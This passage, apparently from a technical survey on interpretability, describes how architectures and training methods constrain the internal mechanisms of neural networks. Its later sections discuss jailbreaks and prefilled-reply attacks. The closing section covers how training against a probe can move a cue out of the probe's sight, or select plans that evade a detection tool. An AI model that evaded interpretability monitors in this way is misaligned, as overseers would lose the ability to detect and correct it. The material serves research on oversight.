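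If the difference remains, researchers can look for an input on which the proposed mechanisms would produce different outputs. For a network that may rely on either a box or the object, that input is an image with the box in the wrong place. More test images of the usual kind would not help. When no such input exists, as with the shared and separate networks, researchers can train both networks on the same new data and compare them on inputs that the new data leave out.

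To show that an internal difference caused a difference in behaviour, researchers have to change the part that differs and see whether the behaviour changes with it, as it largely did when Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns. An internal difference can still serve as a warning without being the cause. The attention patterns that Li and Kaufmann's team recorded, for example, predicted the networks' rules but did not always support them. Causal features may give more reliable warnings. Across five tasks, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that internal features that help cause a model's answers predicted whether those answers would be right better than other features did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of input.

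Finding no difference in behaviour is much weaker evidence. Researchers can try all 12,769 inputs for addition mod 113, but a language model has far too many possible prompts to check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current interpretability. Two language models that agree on every test so far may still disagree on the next one, unless a symmetry of the architecture accounts for the whole internal difference between them.

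## Architectures that restrict the mechanism

An architecture can rule out some mechanisms before training, whereas testing can reveal an unwanted mechanism only after training has produced it. The architecture determines which connections exist and which weights can vary separately, so training cannot reach a solution that the architecture cannot express, however low that solution's loss would be.

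### One rule for every position

Suppose four sensors sit in a circle, with readings x₁ to x₄, and a layer has one output per sensor. If every output reads every sensor, the layer has 16 weights. If each output reads only its own sensor and the next one, it has eight. A convolution has just two, because it uses the same pair of weights, called a kernel, at every position:

y₁ = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂

y₂ = k₁x₂ + k₂x₃

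y₃ = k₁x₃ + k₂x₄

y₄ = k₁x₄ + k₂x₁

With k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1, each output is the change from one sensor to the next. Suppose only the first two sensors vary in the training data, while the others stay at zero. In the eight-weight layer, the four weights that read x₃ and x₄ have no effect on the loss, so they can take any value. In the convolution, fitting y₁ is enough to determine both weights, so the layer works for all four sensors.

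Any change to how y₃ depends on x₄ also changes how y₁ depends on x₂ in the same way. If the third sensor were faulty and needed its own correction, this layer could not learn one.

The convolution is equivariant, so rotating the readings by one position rotates the outputs by one position. This holds for every input, including out-of-distribution ones, even before training starts. Image networks are usually only approximately equivariant, because most pad the image borders with zeros.

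Lžičař proves a general formula for how much freedom an exact symmetry leaves in a classifier. The symmetry sorts input-answer pairs into groups of equivalent pairs, and inputs into groups of equivalent inputs. The number of independent changes to the predictions is the number of pair groups minus the number of input groups. For modular addition, this gives the p − 1 changes of the shared rule, and trained networks whose architecture imposes that rule allowed exactly that many.

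A penalty that only pushes copies of a weight towards each other gives a weaker result. If the copies can differ at all, the number of possible changes can rise sharply, although Lžičař shows that the added changes have little effect on the predictions when the departure from symmetry also has little effect on them.

This symmetry also rules out some algorithms, because it requires the score for an answer c to depend only on a + b − c. The clock algorithm meets this requirement, but the pizza algorithm on a single circle does not, because its scores also depend on a − b. A weaker symmetry that covers only equal shifts of a and b would allow both. Neither symmetry determines which circles a network uses. Weight sharing therefore guarantees that a network treats inputs related by the symmetry in the same way, but separate runs can still learn different kernels or frequencies.

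### Limiting the number of connections

A designer can also remove most of a network's weights instead of tying them together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI transformers on Python code this way. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

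To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained on-off switches to find the fewest units that reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. They froze all other units at their average activity. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights that join the remaining units. When sparse and dense models predicted code comparably well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

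The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit's components have 41 connections in total, which is few enough to inspect their other uses too.

The method guarantees few connections but only encourages each unit to represent one concept. Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units, especially in harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

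Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, greater sparsity also makes predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

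### Whether smaller circuits are the same circuits

Limiting the number of connections does not determine where they go. If ten of a matrix's 1,000 weights may be nonzero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. Many of these choices differ only in the order of the units, but many do not. Which connections remain depends on which weights grow early in training.

Even within one sparse model, repeated searches can find different circuits. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the search data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many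 of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts.

This happens because the search is itself output-level training with a penalty on size. Its loss did not separate the two rules, so the search often found one that the full model was not relying on. Drori even extracted a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". That circuit had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the genuine pronoun task.

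Drori points out that these results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also set the removed units to zero, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits than freezing the units at their averages. Gao and colleagues did check that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task.

Sheng and Fu (2026) come closest to a test across training runs in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs, using three random seeds at each of five levels of sparsity. For each network, they grouped the connections in a circuit by layer and component type, and listed the ten highest-scoring groups. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of groups on both divided by the number on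 at least one, so two lists that share seven groups would score 0.54. The overlap between seeds was 0.36 for dense models, rose to 0.55 at 75% sparsity, and fell back to 0.38 at 90%.

The rise may be partly due to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same network, the overlap expected from random lists of candidate groups was about 0.6 for the dense network and at least 0.75 for the sparse one. The comparisons between seeds have no such baseline. The groups are also coarse, so two circuits could match on this measure and still do different things.

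Attention heads overlapped much more, at 0.95 between seeds at 90% sparsity, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the numbering of heads is arbitrary in each run. Many heads also had tied scores, and the ranking placed tied heads in numerical order. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap between a dense model and a 75%-sparse one from 0.67 to 0.03. It is still unknown whether sparse training leads to the same circuit in every run.

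Making an existing model sparse can also change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention added after the original training. On two tasks, its most important attention heads overlapped with those of the original by only about 40% to 50%. A readable circuit in the sparse version may therefore not show how the original model works.

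### Modules and named units

A modular design divides a network into parts and limits what passes between them. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, notes that standard training does nothing to ensure modularity. Leon added several controls to the hidden units of small networks that generalise only late in training. Regulating each unit's activity helped generalisation most, followed by changing which connections exist. Such controls encourage better organisation without assigning a function to any part.

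Dividing the network into modules beforehand does not necessarily determine what each module computes either. Suppose the outputs of two modules must add up to x₁ + x₂. If both modules receive both inputs, one can output x₁ + x₂ while the other outputs zero, or one can output x₁ + 5x₂ and the other −4x₂.

The result changes if the first module, f, receives only x₁ and the second, g, receives only x₂. For the sum to be right for every pair of inputs,

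f(x₁) − x₁ = x₂ − g(x₂)

The left side does not depend on x₂ and the right side does not depend on x₁, so both must equal a constant. Each module therefore has to output its own input, apart from a constant that one adds and the other subtracts. This argument requires training data in which the inputs vary separately. If x₁ always equalled x₂, the first module could output 2x₁ and the second 0. Even with ideal data, each module could compute its output from a table or by a rule. Gradient routing addresses the same problem by controlling which parts of the network are updated during training, so that chosen parts learn chosen functions, instead of restricting the connections between parts.

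A concept bottleneck model splits a network into two parts. The first part estimates a list of named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red patch, and the second must identify the species from those estimates alone. This design guarantees that all the information the second part receives about the image passes through the named units. Training determines whether each unit represents the concept it is named after. It usually includes a separate loss on concept labels, in which case it is not purely output-level.

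The main weakness is leakage, where a unit carries information beyond its label. Suppose there are four equally common species, two with a red patch and two without, and the patch is the only concept. A network could set the unit as follows:

| Species | Red patch | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.99 |
| B | Yes | 0.90 |
| C | No | 0.10 |
| D | No | 0.01 |

The unit is right for every bird when its value is rounded to yes or no. But the second part of the network can use the exact value to tell all four species apart, although the concept separates them only into pairs. This leak raises the average concept loss by about 0.05 compared with using 0.99 and 0.01 throughout. It can lower the species loss by up to 0.69, which is the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers. Joint training on the two losses will therefore tend to favour the leak unless the concept loss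 has a much larger weight.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user sees 0.10 for a bird that does have a red patch and changes it to 1, the network will answer A even if the bird is a B.

Rounding the unit to 0 or 1 before passing it on limits it to one bit, which caps accuracy at 50% in this example. A designer can restore the accuracy by adding more concepts or an unnamed channel around the bottleneck, but the channel removes the guarantee. With many rounded units, a network could still pass extra information by giving some concepts the wrong values, so designers need to check that the values are correct as well as binary.

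### Wiring copied from a fly's compass

A wiring diagram that specifies individual connections restricts a network much further. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, built networks from maps of the neurons and synapses that track which way a fruit fly is facing. In the fly, a bump of activity moves around this circuit as the animal turns. The weight from neuron i to neuron j in the model is

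sign of i × gain of i × number of synapses from i to j × a constant

Training can change each neuron's gain, which scales all of its outgoing connections together, but it cannot add connections or change their relative strengths. In a stricter version, all neurons of one type share a gain. Biases and the input and readout weights remain trainable. The networks receive a heading for five time steps and must then output it without further input, and the loss depends only on the heading they output.

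Yad and Nabila first ran a pilot on the wiring of one male fly. They compared the real wiring with shuffled versions that kept each neuron's number of connections. A maximal shuffle moved 70% of the connections. The table shows the range of errors among the networks that trained successfully.

| Wiring | Error after 40 steps | Error after 200 steps | Networks with a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.6–1.2° | 4.4–18.0° | 4 of 4 |
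| 25% shuffle | 3.6–8.9° | 13.5–32.9° | 0 of 6 |
| Maximal shuffle | 1.0–4.9° | 3.6–9.3° | 0 of 6 |

The maximally shuffled networks held headings about as well as the real wiring, somewhat worse over the short test and often better over the long one. But with the real wiring, the states that stored different headings formed a ring, while with shuffled wiring they formed a distorted loop that failed the test for a ring. At a coarser level the two mechanisms are alike, since both store a heading as a position on a loop.

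The main experiment used the real wiring of four flies. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, and 31 of those met both criteria set in advance: their activity formed a ring, and after a disturbance it returned to the ring at least five times faster than it drifted along it. This is good evidence that the ring recurs across seeds and animals. The evidence that the real wiring produces the ring is weaker, because Yad and Nabila tested shuffled wiring only in the pilot, with 12 networks based on a single fly.

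The trained networks were also fragile. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error from about 1° to between 10° and 28°. A network can hold a heading only if activity neither grows nor fades along the ring, and a small change in the weights upsets that balance. The shuffled networks in the pilot were just as sensitive.

This fragility matters because maps of the same circuit differ. Within one fly, replacing only the software that detects synapses changed the mapped wiring by about 80% as much as the smallest difference between two flies. When Yad and Nabila moved trained gains from one fly's wiring to another's, the median error was 82° to 92°, compared with 90° for guessing. Moving the gains to a differently filtered map of the same fly raised the error to between 13° and 74°.

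Networks trained with noise were more robust but less precise, with a typical error of 11.7° on their own wiring at a medium noise level. Yad and Nabila moved these networks between maps and then retrained about 30 gains, one per cell type. The median error fell to 8° when the maps differed only in filtering, but it was still 61° when they used different synapse detectors and 57° when they came from different flies. The same kind of mechanism therefore appeared on every real wiring, but the settings that made it work were specific to one map.

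### When a restriction fixes the algorithm

Removing a path affects the mechanism only if training would have used that path. For example, holding attention constant in a modular-addition network stops the attention layer from multiplying its inputs, but the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that most networks with ordinary attention make little use of that ability.

The wiring in the fly models specified every connection but still left some freedom, since five of the 36 trained networks missed at least one of the criteria for a ring. A restriction fixes the algorithm only when every remaining way to fit the data uses the same steps. Giving two modules separate inputs comes close to fixing the algorithm, because the designer has already decided what information each module receives. Requiring a network to score answers to modular addition by a + b − c also comes close, because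 the architecture already contains most of the rule.

Designers can impose such restrictions when they know the symmetry or the parts of the task in advance. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model must do. Designers can impose sparsity without such a description, but it limits how many connections a model has, and training still determines the algorithm.

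## Training methods that act on the mechanism

Developers can change what training rewards without changing a network's architecture. Some methods are general, such as weight decay, which favours small weights whatever the task, and the wiring penalties that made recurrent networks more alike. Others target a specific mechanism, such as reliance on one cue instead of another, or a chosen sequence of steps. Most of these add a measurement to the training objective, but many different mechanisms may satisfy that measurement, just as they may satisfy an output loss.

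### Copying a teacher's outputs

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce all the probabilities that a trained network (the teacher) outputs. For a photograph of a cat, these might be 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck, which is more informative than the label "cat". Engineers often divide both networks' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At very high temperatures, the loss approaches the squared difference between the two sets of scores, so unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues needed roughly this kind of distance to guarantee similar final layers.

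Even with a rich target, the loss compares the teacher and student only on the student's training inputs. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested what a student inherits under these conditions. As in the earlier experiments with boxes and cows, they identify a mechanism by the input attributes that a network's answers depend on. Their images could contain three cues to the class: a photograph, a picture of clothing and a small box whose position depends on the class. The teacher's and student's data could each contain any combination of these cues, which gave 49 pairings.

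When the box was present in both datasets, students learned to use the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teachers also favored the box, so this could count as faithful copying. But a student could also learn to use clothing when its teacher had never seen any. If the clothing and the box always agree in the student's data, the clothing predicts the outputs of a teacher that uses the box as well as the box does.

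Wu and colleagues tried two stricter losses. Jacobian matching compares how the two networks' outputs respond to tiny changes in each pixel. A teacher that uses the box does not respond to changes in the clothing, so the loss penalizes a student that relies on the clothing. The other loss makes the last hidden layers of the two networks informative about each other. With either loss, students less often picked up cues that their teachers did not use, but neither loss transferred the teacher's mechanisms perfectly.

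Jacobian matching restricts which functions the student can learn, but not which mechanisms it can use to compute a given function. The same is true of the similar penalty that Olah used on transcoders.

### Reporting a quantity and using it

A developer who wants a network to use an intermediate step can train it to output the result of that step as well, but the network may still compute its final output without using that result. Suppose a network is trained to output the sum x₁ + x₂ and a prediction, 2x₁ + 2x₂. It could compute the sum in one hidden unit, use that unit only to output the sum, and compute the prediction from two other units that hold x₁ and x₂ separately. Both outputs would be correct, but changing the value of the first unit would not affect the prediction.

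In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for this separation in small recurrent networks that play a game. In each round, the network reads four records, each of which puts a weight in one of five slots. A first-slot total in the high range switches a hidden mode on, one in the low range switches it off, and one in the middle range leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the range of the next round's first-slot total, and the right probabilities depend on the mode. Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals and counted misreads, cases where the predictions fitted a wrong range better than the right one. The rows in the table are comparable only within each group.

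| Comparison | Network | Misreads in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Added output | Predicts only | 58, 328, 87 |
| | Also reports the five totals | 473, 648, 815 |
| Connection | Reported totals do not reach the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
| | A fixed copy passes them to the prediction | 259, 69, 58 |
| | The network passes them on while still learning them | 117, 43, 39 |
| Format of exact totals supplied as input | One unit per possible value | 0, 0, 2 |
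| | Fractions of the maximum | 317, 121, 10 |

Training the networks to report the totals made their predictions worse. The networks reported all five totals correctly in 79% to 84% of cases. In hundreds of cases per run, the network reported a first total in the right range but misread it in the prediction. Feeding the reported totals into the prediction cut these misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The prediction could still draw on the original records, so the improvement does not show that it relied on the totals alone.

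Training on the prediction loss alone also failed to preserve a useful step that the networks could already perform. Tsiokos took three networks that added up all 1,555 test sequences correctly and continued training them on only the prediction loss. After one AdamW update, the networks got 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. When Tsiokos blocked the prediction loss's gradient from reaching the part that computes totals, all 1,555 stayed correct.

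These networks have about 40,000 weights and play one artificial game, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other networks. But in any network, an added output ensures only that the layers it reads from contain enough information to compute the quantity, not that the main prediction uses that information.

### Supervising the response to a change

A loss can also score how a model's outputs change when its input changes, even without a known correct output for the changed input. *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies such a loss to models that forecast controlled systems, such as greenhouses and patients in intensive care. The models receive a history and a plan of future actions. People would use them to compare plans, so a forecast should respond correctly when the plan changes.

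Zhang and colleagues listed 21 relations whose direction is known in advance, such as that opening a greenhouse vent lowers the air temperature and that a vasopressor raises blood pressure. They shifted one action in the plan and recorded how often the forecast moved in the known direction. They call this score mechanism consistency, but it depends only on inputs and outputs, so it describes the model's function rather than its internal process. On four of the five datasets with such relations, the most accurate type of model did no better than chance. Doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, so a model that fits the records well can learn to associate higher doses with lower pressure.

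The researchers' remedy, directional supervision, adds a penalty equal to the share of the response that goes the wrong way. If a higher dose should raise four forecasts but changes them by +3, +1, −1 and −1, the wrong-way share is 2/6, or 0.33. With this penalty on 12 of the relations, average consistency on each rose above 0.99, including one for a greenhouse vent that had been at 0.196. Forecast error hardly changed. The researchers only shifted actions upwards during training, yet the models also responded correctly to downward shifts.

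The nine relations without a penalty are a better test of whether the models learned how the systems work. Most of the held-out drug relations stayed below chance, and three relations moved further from the right direction. One was a building's thermostat in cooling mode. The penalty covered the same thermostat in heating mode, where the declared effect has the opposite sign, so the models may have learned one response and applied it in both modes.

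Directional supervision therefore constrains little beyond the sign of the chosen responses. The penalty is zero whether the forecast pressure rises by 1 unit or by 30. A model could avoid the penalty by learning a separate correction for each listed action, which would explain the mixed results on the other relations.

### Training on swaps

Activation patching can serve as a training signal as well as a test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. A researcher writes a small program for the task and assigns each of its variables to particular units in the network. Training then copies those units' activity on one input into the network's run on another, makes the same swap in the program, and penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's.

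Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 0, 0.5, 0.55 or 1.05 for the four possible inputs, so the network is always right. In the intended program, one variable holds p, the other holds q, and the answer is true if both are 1. The researchers assign h₁ to p and h₂ to q.

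If the network runs on p = 0, q = 1, but with h₁ set to the value it has for p = 1, q = 0, then h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5. They add up to 0.95, and the output is false. The same swap in the program sets both variables to 1, so the network should output true. The network gets p = q = 1 right only because each unit also depends slightly on the other input.

Of the 32 possible swaps, the original network got 26 right. One training step on a failed swap raised the weights slightly, after which the network got all 32 right. Each unit still carried 0.05 of the other input, but the correct answers no longer depended on it. The swaps thus determine which program-level steps the network follows, but not every detail of its weights. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly describes how the network responds to all such swaps. None of the other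 methods here gives as strong a guarantee about the algorithm.

In practice, training covers only a sample of swaps, and the choice of sample matters a lot. In one task, the network sees a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should name. Certain digits never appear in certain positions during training. The table gives results on new grids where they do.

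| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers after internal swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 21% |
| Added outputs for the four digits | 0% | 21% |
| Internal swaps within one position | 0.1% | 17% |
| Internal swaps within and between positions | 94% | 95% |
| Swapped pieces of the input images | 91% | 92% |

Adding outputs did not help, which fits the game experiments. Swaps within one position worked 99% of the time on the training grids but failed on new ones, so success on the training swaps did not determine the network's behaviour on other grids. Swaps between positions worked because they placed each digit's internal code in positions where that digit had never appeared. Swapping pieces of the images worked nearly as well, so on this task most of the benefit came from new combinations of digits and little from access to the network's internals.

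The difference between behaviour and mechanism was clearer on a language task, in which the network had to judge how two sentences relate. The program did this through an intermediate result about their verb phrases. A network trained on sentences with swapped phrases answered very well, but very few swaps of its internal states had the same effect as in the program. Interchange training in the middle or later layers gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Networks that answered equally well therefore had different internal structures, and training with the internal loss produced the one the researchers wanted. Results were weaker on a navigation task, where the network trained with the best combination of methods carried out only 15% of commands that required a new direction.

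The researchers choose which units to swap, so the remaining units can affect the output in ways the program doesn't describe. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should output 3x + 2. Suppose it adds three units with values 3x, 1 + x and 1 − x. If only the first unit corresponds to a variable in the program, every swap gives the right result, although the other two units also depend on x. A stricter version of the method swaps the other units too and penalises any change in the output. Changing x from 1 to 5 in the second unit alone would raise the output by 4, so this network would fail. Units that don't correspond to a variable can still add a constant, and the guarantee covers only inputs like those in training.

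Even the strict version doesn't constrain how the network carries out each step. The grid program treats recognising a digit as a single step, so the network can recognise digits in any way that works. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) also points out that researchers supply both the causal model, which here is the grid program, and its alignment with the network. That is feasible for naming a digit in a grid, but not yet for most of what a language model does.

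### Choosing where learning happens

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which examples, without requiring a program for the task. For example, a network that computes (u + v)x might start with both weights at zero and be trained to output 6x. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and ends with u = v = 3. If the developer blocks the gradient to v, training ends with u = 6 and v = 0. Both networks have zero loss, but the second uses only u to produce the output.

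*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. Images of 0 to 4 could update only the first half of this code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second. A penalty on activity discouraged storing extra information in either half. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Results hardly varied over 20 runs, so the method put the information in the same half each time.

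The effect can spread beyond the examples that developers label. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's residual stream, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely aligned with that coordinate. The researchers call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it for related examples, so training is less likely to build the feature elsewhere.

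A region trained to hold one capability may also support others. In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 words about viruses and disease to a chosen region and then deleted it. The loss rose by 1.7 on virology texts and by 1.9 on general text, so the region had also contributed substantially to predicting general text. A little further training reversed most of the increase on general text but less of the increase on virology texts.

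*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that limits the spill in both directions. It lets labelled examples of a topic update only the region reserved for that topic, and switches the region off while the network learns from examples known to be about something else. Shilov and colleagues reserved a region for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, and later deleted that region. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, about as many as a model that had never trained on articles about biology or neighbouring subjects. This was seven times as many as were needed after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Training took 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. In a separate experiment with two languages, less information leaked out of the reserved region as models grew from 8 million to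 64 million parameters.

Routing determines where a network stores an ability much more than how the ability works. For example, a region reserved for modular addition could hold a table of memorized answers or a general rule for computing them. Knowing the location is enough to remove the ability, but not to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Matching internal states across prompts

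Consistency training addresses variation across inputs to one network. It pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version, which asks the same question but adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's guess at the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) formally describes the output version, which samples the original model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped one.

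Internal versions instead match the activity on the words that the two prompts share. The oldest penalises the squared distance between residual streams. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more, one for the attention patterns of every head and one for the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward loss is

1 − cosine of the angle between the clean and wrapped activity

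averaged over words and layers. It ignores the size of the activity, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as a perfect match. The attention loss leaves open what each head passes on.

All three internal versions reduced the tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer, and the attention version did best of the four methods on one test of this. The internal versions failed on prefilled replies, where an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Gautam and colleagues explain that the attacker's text comes after the whole prompt, so activity on the prompt is the same with or without the attack and there is nothing to match. Output training eliminated the problem. It also worked when repeated rejection led a model to produce increasingly distressed replies, while all three internal versions made the distress worse.

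The next table shows how training on one problem affected others in Gemma-3-27B. Lower values are better. The researchers chose three of their most successful interventions for this comparison.

| Training | Suggested answers | Jailbreaks | Distress | Prefilled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward activity, on suggested answers | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
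| Outputs, on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Outputs, on distress | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training this model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, barely changed how often they succeeded, but it helped with the other three problems. Training the model to stay calm and keep engaging when rejected made it much easier to jailbreak. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training transfers when two problems need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones.

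They also compared the internal changes, using the smaller Gemma-3-4B and questions with suggested answers. The three internal losses shifted activity in similar directions, and training on one of them reduced the other two. Copying one middle-layer activation from an internally trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gained on questions where the original had followed the suggestion. Output training targeted the same behaviour but shifted activity in a different direction, although its effect also passed through the residual stream. The evidence comes from one model and one problem, and all four methods trained only small additions to the attention weights, which may have made the three internal methods look more alike.

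A perfect match would make the model process a wrapped question the same way it processes the clean prompt, whether that way is good or bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that this kind of training can reinforce undesirable behaviour that the model already has.

### Interpretability tools as training signals

The internal losses described so far compare a network's activity with a reference, such as a program or a clean prompt. A more ambitious proposal is to use interpretability tools to assess what a network is learning and steer its training accordingly. The main objection is that training can produce the desired reading from the tool without changing the process the tool was meant to measure.

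Suppose a network relies on a misleading cue carried by one hidden unit. A probe reads that unit, and training penalises the reading. The network can stop using the cue or move it to another unit. Either change brings the penalty to zero, but moving the cue leaves the outputs unchanged. The linear networks of Braun and colleagues could change their hidden activity in many ways without changing their outputs, and a decoder fitted to the original activity failed after such changes.

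Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues for training that acts on the mechanism. Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, accepts that simple versions fail. It proposes breaking each update into parts with readable labels and keeping only the wanted ones. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang would normally learn both the arithmetic and the slang, and the aim is to keep only the arithmetic. Deleting the "pirate" direction from the gradient does not work, because the model learns to represent the slang in another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that do not work against what the data reward, and reports that some have held up in its experiments so far.

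Goodfire's main example is a probe that detects made-up facts. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, and its readings serve as rewards for the model being trained. Goodfire reports that this reduced such errors over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. But the frozen copy's activity depends only on the text it reads, so two models that write the same text receive the same reward. The reward therefore scores the trained model's output, even though it is computed from another network's internal activity. This removes the direct incentive to hide information from the probe, but it doesn't constrain the trained model's mechanism.

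Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the objection for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough that nothing in the model can escape detection. He defends only a different design, modelled loosely on the brain, in which one part of the system learns beliefs by prediction and a separate part learns how desirable each thought or plan is. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward updates only the part that learns desirability, so no gradient trains the beliefs to evade the tool.

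In a later correction, Byrnes notes that if the system happens to contain a plan that does what the tool is meant to catch but doesn't trigger it, the reward will still favour that plan. Separating the two parts therefore prevents training from directly creating an evasion, but not from selecting one that already exists. A reply to the post suggests using gradient routing to build the separation into an ordinary network. It adds that nobody knows whether a network has distinct parameters for desires, or how to create them without making the network less capable.

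Goodfire also proposes using fast tools during training and different, slower and more thorough ones to test the network before release. This helps only if the two sets of tools miss different problems, and Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. An intervention would be a more independent check than another probe of the same kind. For example, in the network with the misleading cue, changing the cue in the input would still change the answer if training had only moved the cue to another unit.
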